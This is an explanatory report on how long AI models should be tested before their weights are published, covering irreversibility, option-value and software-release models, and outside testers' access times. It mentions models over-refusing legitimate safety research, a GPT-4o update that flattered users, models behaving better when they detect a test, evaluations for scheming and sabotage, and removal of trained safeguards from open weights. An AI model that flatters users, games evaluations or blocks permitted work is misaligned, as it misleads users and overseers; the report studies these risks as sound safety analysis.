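# How long AI models should be tested before their weights are published

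## What becomes irreversible when model weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Developers usually test a model before they release it. Deciding how long to test is harder when they plan to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them afterward.

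Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. They generally trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but the gap is small in at least one dangerous field, hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

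### What a downloader gets

The largest models have trillions of weights, whose values are set during training. The trained model is a set of very large files plus a fairly small amount of code that runs an input through them. To publish the weights, a developer typically uploads those files to Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models.

An open-weight release may include only the weights. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Stanford computer scientist James Landay complains that people confuse "open weight" with "open source", a term that should also cover enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify the whole system. The developer of an open-weight model can keep the training data secret, so a downloader often cannot look up what went into the model and has to test it to find out what it can do.

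People also need hardware, money and skill to use a model once they have its files. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, call this access and distinguish it from release. Even at reduced numerical precision, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at roughly $25,000 each. A small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger one ran on a personal computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as the Llama model, so very few people will run it at home.

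A model's size slows its spread less than these figures suggest, because other companies can host it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, had planned to publish the model's weights on 27 July 2026. Late that evening, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, already offered K3 from seven providers.

Anyone who has downloaded the weights and has the hardware can run the model without sending data to its developer, train it further for their own tasks, and share the result. The UK AI Security Institute counts these as benefits, and adds that a downloaded model gives its users a base that no provider can change or withdraw. People building products on the model will want that stability, but it also means that the developer cannot repair those copies when someone finds a fault.

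### The remedies a developer gives up

In a hosted release, users reach the model through the developer's servers, using a chat page or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. The developer can therefore monitor traffic, limit how fast a user sends requests and block users, as Solaiman and colleagues describe. It can also put filters around the model or replace it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, because it had made the model flatter users and feed their anger and doubts. The update had reached all users by a Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, which removed much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

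Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from both, after officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone. Fortune reported the shutdown at 12:25 am, seven hours after the order arrived (Kahn, 2026).

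Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. During the suspension, the company trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI, tested both the old and new safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic was able to obey the order because it still controlled access to the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the same episode and argues that developers lose this control once they publish weights, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

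None of these remedies carries over intact to a published model:

- **Rollback.** The developer can put an older version back on its own page, but the copies that people already hold keep running.
- **Patching.** A corrected version reaches only those who choose to download it, and someone misusing the faulty version has no reason to.
- **Monitoring and bans.** The developer sees no traffic from private copies and has no accounts to close.
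- **Filters.** A developer can ship filters alongside the weights, but users who hold the model can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain.

A company that hosts someone else's open model can still monitor and ban people on its own servers. Anyone who wants to avoid that will use another host or a private machine, which is why the UK AI Security Institute describes the developer's options as "lost permanently". Refusals that the developer trained into the model are not a lasting safeguard either, because people who hold the weights can remove them. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes its own models, accepts this in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) for its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI acknowledges that it can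 neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also point to thousands of versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards.

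The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) notes that developers can still slow a model's spread by halting downloads, and that a safer replacement can lead people to stop using the old model sooner. Both measures reduce the number of people who hold the model, but neither does much about a determined person who already has it. With WizardLM 2, a few hours were enough for people to make copies.

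### Four clocks

Much depends on the time before publication because the developer can do so little afterwards. The evaluation window runs from when testers first get access to a near-final model until its weights are published. Four other measures of time are easy to confuse with it and with each other.

| Clock | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Internal testing | The time company staff spend testing candidate models before release |
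| Outside testers' calendar access | The days from the outsiders' first access to the end of that access, or to release |
| Outside testers' working time | The days or hours within that access when they are actually testing |
| Hosted-to-weights gap | The time from the first hosted release to the publication of the weights |

Anthropic's June statement combines several of these. Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own teams tried to break the model's safeguards "for thousands of hours in total". The weeks are calendar time, while the hours are working time added up across insiders and outsiders. A total in hours is little help in judging whether the testers had long enough. Ten people working full time for five weeks put in 2,000 hours, and so do fifty people in a single week, but the fifty have much less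 chance to follow up on something odd that they notice late in the week.

Between a model's hosted release and the publication of its weights, the public can use the model, but nobody outside the company can alter it freely. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to hosted users in mid-July 2026, and its Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), then showed a countdown to the release of the weights. UK AISI planned to run its hacking comparison on K3 only once the weights were public, so the gap of a week or two gave that comparison no time before publication.

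Even if the testing window is measured correctly, the model tested may not be the one released, because developers save many checkpoints, or versions of a model at different stages of training. Different versions can also share a name. In about a year, OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each with new training. For each update, staff often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it again. OpenAI's early view of the April 2025 failure was that several changes that had looked good individually may have produced the flattery in combination. A clean result on an earlier checkpoint is therefore limited evidence about the released model if training has continued since. One advantage of published weights is that the files stay the same, so anyone can later repeat a test on exactly what the developer released.

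### Who tests, and with what access

Company staff test a model first and can see the most. At OpenAI they run automated test sets and safety evaluations, spend hours talking to the model, and try it on a small share of users. Government institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI test some models before release, chiefly for risks to national security and public safety. Developers also bring in specialist red teams, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to its open-weight model Inkling. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI covered the treatment of vulnerable users, FAR.AI covered weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage by the model itself. Academic researchers often can't test a model until its weights are published. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent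 researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

What these people can learn depends on the access the developer gives them. With hosted access, testers send inputs and read outputs. They can measure what the model does when asked, equip it with tools, and look for ways around its safeguards, but they cannot find out what it would do after someone had altered it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) reports that outside assessments are most often limited to this level. Another reason to want more access is that some models can tell a test from real use and may behave better during the test, so outputs alone may mislead (Apollo Research, 2026).

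Fine-tuning access lets outsiders see how a model behaves after it has been altered, while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The tester supplies the training data and the developer runs the training, so the developer can still monitor the work and stop it. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, and treats it as a stage between hosted use and published weights.

With the full weights, a tester can alter the model in any way and study its internal workings while it runs. The UK AI Security Institute ranks audits with this level of access as one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, along with keeping dangerous material out of the training data. It also calls for adversarial fine-tuning before an open-weight release, in which testers train the model further to see how dangerous a bad actor could make it. When Casper and colleagues published their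 review in March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this before release.

The limited access that outside testers usually get is poorly suited to an open-weight release. Before publication, they mostly have less access to the model than anyone will have the day after. They cannot try things that anyone will then be free to do, and extra weeks of hosted access do not change that. Developers do have reasons to limit access, since a leak from a tester would amount to publishing the weights by accident, and supporting outside teams takes staff time.

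Test results also have to be judged by marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A model that can help with a dangerous task adds little marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download, but may add a great deal if none is.

Testers don't have to find every fault before a model's weights are published. If the model is bad at Portuguese or careless with citations, the developer can release a better one, and the users who mind will switch. But suppose someone discovers, a month after publication, that a modest amount of further training turns the model into a competent guide to attacking power grids. Grid operators can hurry to strengthen their systems, but the developer can do little more than warn them, and the people most interested in the discovery will keep their copies. How long to test a model before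 publication therefore depends on which facts about it nobody could adequately act on afterwards, and how long testers need to establish them.

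## How theory sets the length of a wait before an irreversible step

Economists studied this kind of problem in the 1970s, with building on wild land as the irreversible step. Software engineers soon took up the narrower question of when a company should stop testing a program and ship it. Drug researchers need to know how much reassurance a trial gives when no patient in it was harmed. All of this work bears on open-weight models, though the three approaches don't combine neatly.

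### Waiting is worthless if the answer is always yes

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) founded the theory of option value, the value of keeping a choice open. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who only compares the average benefit of the road with the average benefit of the forest will build too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. If the forest is left standing, the planner can still build the road next year, when people may know more about what the forest is worth.

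Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to two periods. A planner who preserves the land now can choose again later, once the benefits of each use are known. The later period is then worth E[max(preserve, develop)], the average value of the better use across all possible futures. If the planner instead commits today to a use for the later period, that period is worth only max(E[preserve], E[develop]), the larger of the two average values. The first amount is always at least as large as the second, and the difference is the option value.

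The same calculation works for model weights. Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 40 if it has some dangerous ability, and that the developer puts the chance of danger at 10%. Publishing today is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Suppose also that a test would be certain to reveal the ability, and that the developer would then keep the weights private. Before subtracting any loss from the delay, waiting for the result is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the developer should accept a delay if the loss from it is less than 4. If the test catches the danger only half the time, waiting is worth 7, which justifies a loss of up to 2. If the developer will publish whatever the test shows, waiting is worth only 5 minus the loss from the delay.

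An evaluation window that ends in publication on a fixed date has almost no option value. Testers may still find faults that the developer can repair before then, which can be worth a lot, but that is a different benefit and doesn't help with faults that can't be repaired in time. The OECD says option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, adds a condition from the management literature, that there must be a meaningful decision left to make at the end of the wait. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the corresponding point about weights, opposing any advance commitment to publish them regardless of the risks.

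The value of a real option, here the option to delay an irreversible investment, depends on how uncertain the payoff is and how much the delay would lose. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines an $800 factory that makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10% interest rate, building today is worth $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the flexibility is worth $86. The firm should build at once if the chance of a price rise exceeds 88%, because there is then little doubt, or if the factory costs less than $642, because the lost year of sales then matters more than the risk of a bad investment.

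Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed this approach in a 1994 textbook. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains that their option value is not quite the same as the environmental one, although Fisher had argued that it was. The environmental version measures what learning is worth to someone who has already postponed, whereas Dixit and Pindyck's measures how much better postponing is than the best choice available to someone who must act now or never. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Acting today is worth 1 on average. Waiting, and then acting only on good news, is worth 1.5 before any allowance for delay. If delay reduces that value by more than a third, acting today is better, even though waiting would teach the decision maker something useful. So to justify a longer testing window, a developer has to show that more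 tests would be informative enough to outweigh the loss from delay.

Some economists have applied option theory to AI releases, but to study profit rather than safety. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models a firm that decides each period whether to open its AI model irreversibly or keep it closed for another period. A closed model earns API fees and can still be opened later. A firm that followed this reasoning might wait for years without anyone testing the AI model. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, distinguishes cheap, reversible patches from costly, less reversible changes such as a new base model, and predicts that companies will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release. Neither economic model gives a number of days for testing.

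### The best day to stop testing

For a number of days, the software literature is more useful. In 1979, Goel and Okumoto proposed a simple model of how testing uncovers flaws, and in 1980 they used the approach to work out when to release a program. Suppose a program starts with a flaws, and on each day of testing the testers find a fraction b of those that remain. The expected number found by day t is

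m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

Discoveries come quickly at first and then tail off, because there are fewer flaws left to find. Let c1 be the cost of dealing with a flaw before release, c2 the cost of one that surfaces afterwards, and c3 the cost of each day of testing, including whatever the delay costs. If the company releases on day T, and every remaining flaw surfaces eventually, the total cost is

C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·(a − m(T)) + c3·T.

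One more day of testing on day T finds about ab·e^(−bT) flaws. Each one saves c2 − c1, because the company deals with it early. The company should keep testing as long as the day's savings exceed the day's cost, and stop when they are equal. In calculus terms, it sets the derivative of C to zero:

C′(T) = c3 − ab(c2 − c1)·e^(−bT) = 0,

which gives

T* = (1/b)·ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3].

If ab(c2 − c1) is no bigger than c3, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, and the company should release immediately.

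In an invented example, a model has 20 flaws and testers find 5% of the remaining ones each day, so a = 20 and b = 0.05. Dealing with a flaw before release costs 1, and a day of testing costs 2. A flaw found after release might cost 5 if the model is hosted, since the developer can still correct it on its own servers, but 41 if the weights are published, because nobody can patch the copies.

| Cost of a flaw found after release | Best release day | Flaws remaining |
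|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 14 | 10 |
| 41 | About 60 | 1 |
| 401 | About 106 | 0.1 |

The last row shows that the wait grows with the logarithm of the saving from catching a flaw early. As the saving rises from 4 to 40 to 400, each tenfold increase adds 46 days. Irreversibility is a good reason to test for longer, but in this model a harm a hundred times worse justifies a wait much less than a hundred times as long.

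The number of flaws left on the best release day is c3/[b(c2 − c1)], which doesn't depend on how many there were at the start. A model that began with 200 flaws instead of 20 would need another 46 days of testing, and the developer would then release it with the same number remaining. That number is always above zero, so a developer who wants no flaws left has to treat the cost of a late flaw as infinite, which postpones the release forever.

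Later work on software releases also finds that a vendor's ability to repair its product affects when it should ship. *Sell First, Fix Later* finds that being able to issue patches gives a vendor reason to release a buggier product early. *Patching the Cloud* compares software run by the vendor with software run by customers, which is roughly the difference between a hosted model and published weights. It finds that a vendor that runs the software should release it earlier and with more defects, even though that vendor bears a larger share of the cost of those defects.

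### Slow flaws, invisible flaws and flaws that were already out

The worked example assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that ten of the 20 are easy and ten are hard, and that each day testers find 9% of the remaining easy flaws but only 1% of the remaining hard ones. On the first day, they find flaws at the same rate as before. By day 14, they would have found eight or nine on average instead of ten, a difference too small to notice in a single project. By day 60, however, between five and six flaws remain instead of one, and nearly all of them are hard. If late flaws cost 41, the best release day moves only from 60 to 72, when about five flaws still remain. Getting down to one would take about 230 days.

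A falling rate of discovery is weak evidence that a model has few flaws left, because testers may only have found the easy ones. The flaws that matter most for published weights are probably harder to find, since some abilities take specialist knowledge both to notice and to exploit.

Some flaws don't turn up however long testing lasts. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) questions the usual assumption in software engineering that reliability approaches 100% if testing goes on long enough. It cites a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen that combines a failure rate that falls over time with one that stays fixed. In the formula above, the fixed part corresponds to flaws with b = 0. These flaws add the same cost whatever the release day, so they don't change T*. For an outside team with only hosted access, flaws that appear after fine-tuning are of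 this kind.

Testers also can't try methods that nobody has invented yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that improvements made after release can raise a model's capabilities well beyond what its first safety evaluations showed. Longer testing helps only if the new methods arrive during it, so this is a reason to leave a margin when judging the results, or not to publish at all.

The formula also assumes that a flaw found early costs little to fix. That is reasonable for a programming error, but a dangerous ability is harder to fix because people who hold the weights can undo training that makes the model refuse. If the only real remedy is to retrain the model without certain data, c1 may be close to c2, and the formula gives an early stopping time. That result is wrong because the formula leaves out the option to cancel the release. The main value of finding a dangerous ability is that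 the developer can decide not to publish, so the analysis again depends on option value and on whether the developer would really cancel.

The value of c2 is also easy to overstate. It should count only the harm the release adds (its marginal risk). Suppose a late flaw leads to 41 units of harm, but 36 of them would have happened anyway because people could do the same thing with another free model. Then c2 is 5, and the best release day moves from day 60 to day 14. In this example, the existence of a comparable model removes the whole effect of irreversibility.

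All these figures are in working time, not calendar days. Nobody knows a or b for a new language model in advance, so the formula is better for working out whether a change in circumstances should lengthen or shorten the wait than for setting a date.

### What a clean record can rule out

If a model fails in a fraction p of uses, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if testers see no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

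After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the model is then used 100 million times, a rate of 0.03% would mean 30,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but the trials can't rule out 30,000. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version of the bound for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6, and the same 10,000 trials can't rule out about 46,000 failures.

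Drug researchers use the rule with some care. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups of patients, whose smaller numbers make the bounds much looser. If only 300 of a developer's 10,000 test prompts concern chemistry, the bound for chemistry is 3/300, or 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. An AI test that scans answers for a few forbidden words can run for a long time without finding harm because it misses harmful answers that don't contain those words.

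The rule sets a number of trials rather than a number of days. A developer can run automated prompts in parallel, so ten times as many trials need not take ten times as long, but trials that need an expert's time are much harder to multiply. The rule also requires that the trials resemble real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the same software can be far more reliable under one pattern of use than under another. Publishing the weights makes this problem worse because users can change the model itself. Ten thousand trials of the original without a failure put no bound on the failure rate of a retrained version.

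### Forecasting from near misses

Counting only successes and failures leaves out near misses. A model might refuse a thousand dangerous requests and yet have come close to answering several. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses. For each test prompt, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Many prompts that seem to fail turn out to have a small chance of working if someone tries them often enough.

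The forecast uses the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is in the test set. The points fall roughly on a straight line at the extreme end. The researchers extend this line to estimate how effective the worst prompt would be in a much larger set, even one that nobody has run.

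To test their forecasting method, researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to give specific harmful information in reply. From samples of 900 prompts, they forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 prompts was to elicit that information. These forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release a model.

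In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time, and 75% of their predictions were correct. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very effective, because small chances add up over many attempts.

These forecasts improve on the rule of three, which gives only a ceiling, and they could save a developer much testing. But the simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests and drew their prompts from the same source. The simulated attackers also didn't learn from their failures, whereas real attackers do, and they can practise on published weights in private for as long as they like. The forecasts are therefore most convincing for a hosted model with ordinary users. For published weights,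 a developer would at least have to repeat them on versions that testers had deliberately retrained.

### A wait that buys time for defenders

A developer may delay publication to help defenders prepare, as well as to find flaws. It can give an early copy to selected defenders, such as maintainers of widely used software, so that they can strengthen their systems before everyone else gets the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models open-weight release and compares this early-access period with permanent hosted access and with immediate publication, with or without default safeguards.

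The window gives defenders a head start only if they finish their preparations before the weights come out and before capable adversaries get something equivalent elsewhere. If defenders finish at a rate μ per year and adversaries find a substitute at a rate λ, the chance that a window of τ years succeeds is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's illustrative starting values, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, mean that defenders need about five months on average and adversaries a little over a year. With those values, the formula gives a one-month window an 18% chance of success, a three-month window 42% and a one-year window 70%.

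The comparison treats irreversibility as a fixed penalty on publishing weights. With the starting values, the best policy is a defender window of 1.72 years, but it only narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards. Commey warns against reading this length as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, the defender window was best in 31.3% and immediate publication with safeguards in 43.6%, and these shares change considerably with the ranges the analyst picks. The developer in this model also commits to its release plan in advance. Nothing learned during the window can stop publication, so the model leaves out option value.

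A useful theoretical result for setting the window is that waiting longer helps little when adversaries can soon find a substitute model. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries can find an equivalent model in three months, a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time. Extending it indefinitely raises that chance only slightly, and it remains about 11%.

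## How much time outside testers have been given

In the invented example above, the best release day was about day 14 for a hosted model and day 60 for one with published weights. Outside testers of leading models have usually had about a week. Company staff can start earlier and test for longer, so outsiders do only part of the testing, but their part depends least on a developer's judgement of its own product.

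### Published figures for hosted models

Few developers disclose how long outside testers had with a model. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects figures from testers' reports and from system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen made spot checks and corrections. Most entries quote the original wording, but miclchen still advises readers who need verified figures to check the cards and reports.

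The last two rows of the table come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, graded nine AI companies, five of which answered its survey. Among the testers, METR, also a nonprofit, measures how much a model can do on its own, and SecureBio tests for biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm.

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
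| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
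| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Whoever had it longest | Two to three weeks |
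| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Whoever had it longest | Two to three weeks |

OpenAI has given some outside testers more time than the eight days SecureBio had. METR had two weeks or more for three of OpenAI's launches, and an outside team had GPT-5.5 for over two weeks. The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 weekdays.

Outside testers seem to have had more time with earlier models, though the evidence is weak. OpenAI gave red-teamers versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch, and Google gave outside groups Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". The GPT-4o figure covers a whole programme, which ran past the launch into late June, and OpenAI did not state how long any one tester had access.

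Some observers think outside testers get too little time. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, says that Anthropic now leaves only a month or two between models and gives outside testers only days. The commentator objects to the missing evidence, and would probably have been happy to release Opus 4.6 after proper testing. UK AISI had three working days with the model. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint twelve days before launch and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic called the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice".

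Anthropic's descriptions of outside testing for its newer models are hard to compare with the table. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported its first live bug bounty for prompt injection, a week-long contest that rewarded outsiders for slipping hidden instructions to the model. Many people may each spend an evening on a contest like that. Anthropic also reported that UK AISI tested Claude Opus 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

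Testing also has to end early enough for the developer to act on the results. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before OpenAI launched it. UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 ended about four days before launch, and METR delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days before that model's launch. A company can keep working on a problem in a hosted model after launch, but a company about to publish weights would have to use those few days to decide whether to publish at all, and it would probably have written the announcement already.

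### Access, quotas and changing checkpoints

In its survey, the Future of Life Institute also asked companies for the deepest access they gave any outsider before launch. Google DeepMind switched off the filters around Gemini 3.1 Pro relevant to each tester's field. OpenAI and Meta went further and supplied "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The survey listed two deeper levels, fine-tuning without safety checks and direct access to weights or internal activity. None of the three companies reported granting either.

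For an open-weight model, that would leave out the tests that matter most.

All three companies also capped the number of requests testers could send, though the caps were higher than for ordinary customers. A team that needs 30,000 runs but may make only 3,000 a day needs ten days, however many people it has. A shortage of staff can also limit testing. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it lacked the capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. Another two weeks of access might not have changed that decision.

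Developers can also continue training a model while outsiders test it. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that it remarked less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test, which suggested the results were more reliable. But Anthropic reported that these remarks became more common as training continued, and that the finished model made them about as often as Sonnet 4.5. The institute's finding was probably right about the snapshot, but it no longer applied to the model at launch.

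*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the institute has a model work as a research assistant in a simulated AI lab and watches for attempts to sabotage safety research. The institute also checks whether the model can tell such a simulation from real use. Changes late in training could affect both results.

Developers can reduce the problem by giving testers the final version. OpenAI supplied both early checkpoints and final candidates of GPT-5.5, which let testers prepare on the checkpoints and confirm their results on the final candidates. Google DeepMind said in response to the survey that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests. Changes of that size may well be harmless, but outsiders can't confirm this unless they can repeat their tests.

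With hosted models, a finding that comes too late for one version can still improve the next. UK AISI told Anthropic that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes refused to help with legitimate safety research. Anthropic reproduced the refusals and cut the refusal rate on its own set of such requests from around 60% in the 4.5 models to 14% in Opus 4.6.

### Open-weight models with no reported outside testing

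All the models in the table are hosted. Three of the companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's index have published the weights of their models listed there: DeepSeek (V4), Z.ai (GLM-5) and Mistral (Large 3). Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous abilities before release. The institute found no public mention of DeepSeek or Mistral commissioning any. Those two may have arranged tests privately, though a company that had paid for independent testing would have good reason to advertise it.

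In-house testing doesn't obviously make up for this. The institute looked for accounts of elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do) and found none for these three models. It also found no human uplift trials for them, although by then such trials had become uncommon at the hosted-model companies too. OpenAI, for example, had not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since GPT-5.

RAND, an American research organisation, published a broader review in May 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that developers mostly use evaluation methods designed for closed models and that these methods miss risks specific to open ones. It proposes "proportional evaluation" instead. It also reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled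 all four practices for which it reports results, and most fulfilled none.

The exception is probably gpt-oss, the only family with adversarial fine-tuning tests in the review by Casper and colleagues. Casper is also one of the RAND authors. Whichever family it was, the count covers the kinds of testing that developers did and reported, not how many days they took. A developer that skips the relevant tests would gain little from a longer testing period.

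*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls, as UK AISI does, for full-access audits and for adversarial fine-tuning before release, because a developer that publishes weights is in effect releasing every version that others might make from them. The developer therefore has to consider a range of altered models. Downloaders can train a model further, edit particular facts or behaviours, delete parts of it, store its weights at lower precision, blend it with another model or plant a hidden trigger.

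According to the same document, testing a model through prompts alone gives only a lower bound on how badly it could behave. Deliberately tampering with the model gives a better estimate of the worst case, but not an upper bound, since somebody may later find a stronger attack.

Testing altered versions of a model takes longer than testing the original alone. If a team needs two days to test the original and two more for each of eight altered versions, testing them one after another takes 18 working days, not counting the time to produce the versions. A week of hosted access is very short by comparison. More computers would speed up the work, but they may be hard to get. Casper and colleagues single out the computing power needed for fine-tuning and other tampering as an obstacle to testing open models in large numbers.

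### Government tests after the weights were out

CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models, and in two recent cases it published its results weeks after anyone could download the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI evaluated it that month and published the results on 12 December, five weeks after the release. UK AISI likewise planned to wait until the weights of the later Kimi K3 were public.

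Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later, but it gives the company's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have finished the published version at least a month after the release. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own servers. They checked their setup by reproducing two of the scores Z.ai had reported.

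CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model launched in February. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. The US government published this finding several weeks after the model's release, which gave people who wanted a free model for such attacks time to discover it first.

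The delay in testing Kimi K2 Thinking probably did little harm. CAISI found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 at hacking, and in its first month people downloaded it from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as they had downloaded DeepSeek R1 over the same period. But nobody could be sure the delay was harmless until the test was done, and the next model tested late might be more dangerous.

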